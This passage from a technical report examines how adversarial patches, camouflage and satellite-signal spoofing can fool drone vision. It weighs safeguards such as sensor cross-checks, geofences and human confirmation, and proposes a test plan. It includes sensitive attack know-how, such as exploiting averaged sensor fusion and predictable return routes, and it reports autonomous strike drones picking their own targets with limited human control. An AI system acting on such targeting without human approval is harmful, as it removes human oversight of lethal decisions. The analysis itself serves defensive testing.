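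Comparing the camera's motion estimate with inertial sensor readings helps against attacks on visual odometry. If a pattern makes a drone's movement look 10 per cent shorter than it is, the camera's speed estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres a second when the drone flies at 5 metres a second. The speed estimate from an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared drifts by the same amount in ten seconds. The comparison can therefore expose a sudden error, but not one that grows slowly. It also fails if the attacker manipulates both signals so that they agree, as Meng did in simulation.

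How a drone combines its sensors' outputs matters as much as which sensors it has. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that sensor fusion can amplify an adversarial error, and Li and colleagues list fragile sensor fusion among the overlooked problems in robot safety. In a hypothetical example, a patch lowers the camera's score for a car to 0.10 while the lidar software gives it 0.70. If the drone averages the scores, the result is 0.40, which is below a detection threshold of 0.50, so the drone misses a car that its lidar detected.

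The drone could instead report anything that either sensor detects. It would then still report the car, but an attacker could create a false object by misleading only one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree has a different weakness, because misleading one of them is enough to hide a real object. It is safer to keep the two scores separate and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

### Looking again from another position

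A second look from a different angle or height helps against patterns that work from only a few directions or heights. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, for example, the roof patch almost never hid a vehicle viewed from more than 50° off vertical. This result supports taking a second look but doesn't test it, because the simulated drone didn't choose its own second view.

The benefit depends on whether the two views fail together. If each view misses the car with probability p and the correlation between the two outcomes is ρ, the probability that both miss it is

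p² + ρp(1 − p).

If a single view misses the car 30 per cent of the time, two independent views both miss it 9 per cent of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.8, both views miss it 26 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than one view. Two frames taken a moment apart are close to this correlated case.

If a car may have an adversarial patch on its roof, moving the drone to one side is usually more informative than climbing, because climbing also makes the car itself less detailed in the image. But a sideways move may not help against camouflage that covers the whole vehicle, and someone holding an umbrella can turn it to face the drone. A vehicle can also drive away before the second look, so the two results can conflict even though both are correct.

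### Limits on height, angle and light

Operating limits keep the drone from acting alone where nobody has measured its errors. They are most useful when developers express them in pixels, because a limit in metres applies to only one camera. If the detector needs a vehicle of width L to span at least n pixels, the greatest slant range is

R = fL / n.

If a car 1.8 metres wide must span at least 30 pixels, the simulated camera from the altitude section has a maximum slant range of 43 metres. The drone can fly no higher than 43 metres when directly above the car, and no higher than 33 metres at a nadir angle of 40°.

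A low-light limit should use the camera's exposure time, because the hour of the day is a poor guide to how dark the scene is. At an altitude of 30 metres, a drone moving at 10 metres a second blurs the ground by more than one pixel if the exposure is longer than about 1/240 of a second. Above that exposure time, the drone could slow down or stop acting on its own detections.

An altitude limit chosen for ordinary detection may also help an attacker. In the EVD4UAV benchmark, Faster R-CNN detected unpatched vehicles equally well from 50 and 90 metres, but the adversarial patch reduced detection far more at 50. Developers who looked only at clean images would see no reason to prefer 90 metres. For a drone that searches for people, though, that height may leave too few pixels. Flying at a fixed height also helps the attacker, because the patch then has to work at only one scale.

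Demonstrations often leave such limits unclear. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an Arctic test in which heavy fog "challenged our object detection models". The company, which makes AI software for drones, doesn't give the detection rates or a minimum visibility for the drone to act alone.

### Geographic limits

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the drone's software won't let it cross. It limits how far an attack can steer the drone, and can stop the drone from acting on a false identification outside the permitted area. It doesn't help the drone detect a car that an attack has hidden from it.

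In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (September 2026) reported on a Swedish drone demonstration that used Scaleout's software. The headline says the drone "relied on a human-drawn map", but the article mentions only that people set the mission's parameters, started the system and kept a pilot in reserve. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* gives a similar account and does not mention a map. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as its highest priority and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds.

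The developer's own accounts don't confirm the map either. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes target choice based on "mission requirements" and doesn't mention a boundary. Neither does the company's longer account from February, which may concern another flight. Tom's Hardware treats it as separate, and the account lists launcher, command and radar vehicles as targets, not an engineering vehicle. People may have included a map in the parameters they set, but the demonstration isn't evidence that a geographic limit contained the drone.

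Axelera AI's *How DroneStar AI scaled one operator into a whole pack* describes a civilian product in which an operator draws the boundaries of a search area and the drones compute their paths inside it. The operator confirms the plan before launch and can order one drone or all of them to hover, land or return. This is a vendor's account, and it gives no results from flights in which something tried to lure a drone out of the search area.

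A geofence works only if the drone's position estimate is accurate. Sharifi and colleagues report that most small drones use satellite positioning alone for geofencing and returning home, and that interference can make them cross the boundary. If false signals shift the drone's estimated position by 200 metres, it can fly 200 metres past the boundary while its software still places it inside. Developers can add a margin to the boundary or check the satellite position against camera images.

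Even within a perfect boundary, the drone can choose the wrong object. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators believe operators sent a drone to the general area of a petrol station, where it selected its own target.

### Human confirmation

Asking a person to approve an action helps most against false identification. If a printed pattern makes the software report a vehicle that isn't there, an operator can reject the report after looking at the image. To do this, the operator needs the original image, enough time and a working radio link.

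Confirming detections helps much less against attacks that hide vehicles, because a missed vehicle produces no detection to confirm. Scaleout's drone records each detection as a class, a box, a confidence score and a time, then shares the records with the ground station and other drones. An operator who sees only these records has no sign of a hidden vehicle, and a false detection looks as reliable as a real one. Sharing also passes false detections to other drones, so a detection from one camera could look as if several sources had confirmed it.

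Operators can partly correct for this by checking random frames in which the model found nothing. If a share q of those frames contains a hidden vehicle, the probability that k frames include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If 2 per cent of the frames in which the detector finds no vehicle do contain one, an operator who checks 50 of these frames has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one missed vehicle. Checking 150 raises the chance to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the frames are independent and that the operator notices every vehicle. Consecutive frames from one pass are a poor sample because most of them show the same ground.

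Keeping a pilot on standby to intervene is a weaker safeguard than requiring human approval. In the Swedish demonstration, the pilot had at most about two minutes after the search to notice a mistake and intervene. The system resists jamming because it can complete its mission without communication, but if jamming cuts the link, the pilot can neither see a mistake nor stop the drone. If the mission requires human approval, the drone should therefore treat a lost link as a refusal.

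### When the checks disagree

A safeguard that detects a disagreement is useful only if the drone then responds safely. When the detector on Scaleout's drone loses the selected vehicle, the drone flies to the vehicle's last known position and keeps searching. This makes sense for a weapon that must not lose a target behind a wall, but it could bring an inspection drone closer to whatever made the detector lose the vehicle.

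The stored position can also be wrong. Scaleout estimates range from the camera alone, by comparing the size of the box with the known size of the vehicle. The software then combines many estimates xᵢ with confidence scores cᵢ:

x̂ = Σcᵢxᵢ / Σcᵢ.

The company reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent in single frames and 1 to 2 metres after averaging. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors in a consistent direction. If a pattern halves the box's dimensions in every frame, every estimate, and therefore the average, is twice the true distance. If the pattern also raises the confidence score, as the FlyTrap umbrellas do, those estimates get extra weight.

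A drone that follows people should measure distance with a separate sensor and stop approaching when that sensor's reading conflicts with the camera's estimate. At 10 metres a second, it needs 13 metres to stop, assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

The right response depends on the task:

| Task | Response to disagreement | How the response can fail |
|---|---|---|
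| Counting or mapping vehicles | Mark the result as unresolved and look again | Many false alarms leave gaps in the survey |
| Following a person | Hold a distance measured by a separate sensor | The drone loses the person or runs low on battery |
| Landing | Climb away and choose another site | The battery may not allow a second attempt |
| Navigating by camera without satellites | Slow down, then land on ground already checked | The drone may drift while it hovers |

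Attackers can also exploit the fallback. Sharifi and colleagues cite demonstrations in which modest radio interference forced commercial drones into their emergency modes. An attacker who wants a drone to leave may only need to make it return home. If the drone always takes the same route back, the attacker also knows where it will fly next.

### A vehicle found at 30 metres and lost at 60

Suppose an inspection drone with the simulated camera photographs a yard from 30 metres and detects a car with a confidence of 0.82. The drone then climbs to 60 metres to photograph the whole yard. The car's image shrinks from about 107 by 43 pixels to about 53 by 21, and the detector no longer reports the car.

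If a drone stops detecting a car as it climbs, lost resolution is a more likely cause than an adversarial patch, since most patches weaken with altitude. A patch could still be the cause, because a few in earlier tests worked better from higher up. The car may also have left, or a tree may now hide it. The drone should first point its camera at the car's stored position and use a thermal camera or lidar, if it has one, to check that something car-sized is still there.

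Next, the software can shrink the saved 30-metre image to half its width and height and run the detector on it. This imitates the climb without changing the light, the haze or the position of the car. If the detector finds the car in the reduced image but not in the real one from 60 metres, the smaller scale doesn't fully explain the miss, and the drone should check for blur, glare or an obstruction. If the detector misses the car in both, the cause depends on scale. The car may be too small to detect, or a pattern on its roof may be fooling the detector at that size, because shrinking the image shrinks both.

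When the detector misses a car, other cars nearby can help show whether the cause is the drone's altitude or an adversarial pattern. If the detector also misses ordinary cars of the same size, altitude is probably the cause. The software can also cover small parts of the missed car's roof in the image with a neutral colour, one at a time. Covering part of an ordinary car usually removes evidence and lowers the detector's confidence score, so a sharp rise suggests that the covered area was suppressing the detection.

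| Check at 60 m | Suggests lost resolution | Suggests interference |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars of the same size | The detector misses many of them | The detector finds nearly all of them |
| Covering part of the roof in software | The score stays low or falls | The score rises sharply |
| Moving aside at the same distance | The car stays hard to detect, as do its neighbours | The car reappears while its neighbours' scores barely change |

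For the last check, the drone can descend to 46 metres and move 39 metres to one side. This changes the viewing angle to 40° from vertical while keeping the car 60 metres away.

None of these results is proof. A plain square on the roof can also make an ordinary vehicle easier to recognise, as it did with the simulated box truck. Prior odds matter too. Suppose one car in 1,000 carries an effective pattern, the detector misses 70 per cent of such cars at this height and it misses 5 per cent of ordinary ones. After one miss, the probability of a pattern is

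(0.001 × 0.7) / (0.001 × 0.7 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.014,

or 1.4 per cent. If covering part of the roof raises the score 30 times as often for patterned cars as for ordinary ones, a positive result increases the probability to about 30 per cent, provided the two results are independent. That justifies another look, but not an accusation.

When the drone can't determine the cause, it should keep the 30-metre detection and report "vehicle seen at 30 metres, unconfirmed at 60". It shouldn't count the space as empty or land there. If battery and airspace allow, it can return to 30 metres, but no closer, and send the operator the original images from both heights. If the operator doesn't reply, the drone should leave the result unresolved and continue its survey, or return home if its navigation depends on the camera.

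### A test plan

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues find that most current benchmarks suit standard image tasks but are a poor fit for autonomous machines. A test of a deployed drone should cover the model, the safeguards and the flight together. It can begin with single frames, because testing them takes few resources and reveals where the model is weak.

Testers could film at altitudes of 20, 30, 60 and 90 metres, at nadir angles of 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°, and in direct sun, overcast light and dusk, which makes 48 combinations. Filming each vehicle unmarked, with a control pattern and with the patch in every combination would take 144 recordings per vehicle. Some extra recordings should vary the angle at a fixed slant range.

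For each altitude h, angle θ and light condition ℓ, the main result is

Δ(h, θ, ℓ) = P(miss | patch) − P(miss | control).

Testers need to try combinations of altitude, viewing angle and light, because changing one condition at a time could miss a dangerous combination. A patch might have little effect at 60 metres in the sun or at 20 metres at dusk, but hide most cars at 20 metres in the sun. Tests on unmarked vehicles show where the detector fails even without a patch. The operating limits should exclude those combinations, however little a patch lowers detection there.

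Guaranteeing a low miss rate for every combination would take too many trials. Even with no misses, testers need 59 independent trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent. For 48 combinations, that makes 2,832 trials of the patch alone. It is more practical to test every combination a few times and concentrate the other trials at the edges of the proposed limits and wherever the first results look worst.

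Full flights should follow, because an error may change what the drone sees next. Testers should fly the same mission with each version of the vehicle, in random order, and give the operator only the screen used in service. Useful measurements include whether the final report contains the vehicle, how long a warning took, how close the drone came to the pattern and how many false alarms occurred per hour. Some flights should have no pattern but heavy fog, glare or shadow, to measure how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary work.

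Testers can also delete a correct detection in software and watch how the drone responds. This tests the fallback even if their printed patch is too weak to fool the model. In other tests, they should cut the radio link or supply false position data in a controlled simulation. The final round should use patterns designed by people who know about the cross-checks, because a safeguard that stops only unprepared attackers may give operators false confidence.

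### What rules and guidance require

The rules contain general duties to test and to keep people in control, but no clear standard for adversarial tests of drone vision. In the United States, the basic aviation rules for small drones (Part 107) require the remote pilot to check the aircraft before a flight. They don't require an airworthiness certificate or a test against adversarial patterns. The Federal Aviation Administration also requires Remote ID, a broadcast of the drone's identity, position, speed and altitude. This helps others locate the drone but doesn't show whether it has identified a vehicle correctly.

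The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, including adversarial examples. But it excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves unmanned aircraft mainly to separate aviation law. It doesn't set test heights, viewing angles or an acceptable attack success rate.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of weapons against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. This could include camouflage computed to fool a detector, although the directive doesn't prescribe a test for it. According to Tom's Hardware, a UN expert group recently concluded that compliance with the laws of war requires human judgement and control, and its recommendations go to a review in Geneva in November 2026. Amir dates the text to 5 September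 and describes it as non-binding. The text is more about who controls a weapon than how well its camera resists deception.

Technical guidance has a similar gap. NIST's 2025 report defines attacks and discusses ways to reduce them, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark for drones. Sharifi and colleagues note that small drones lack standard benchmarks even for resistance to radio jamming, a much older problem. It is unclear whether newer aviation rules or unpublished military procedures go further. Until a standard exists, buyers can ask suppliers for miss rates by target size in pixels, viewing angle and light, with control patterns for comparison, and for a record of what the drone did after each miss.
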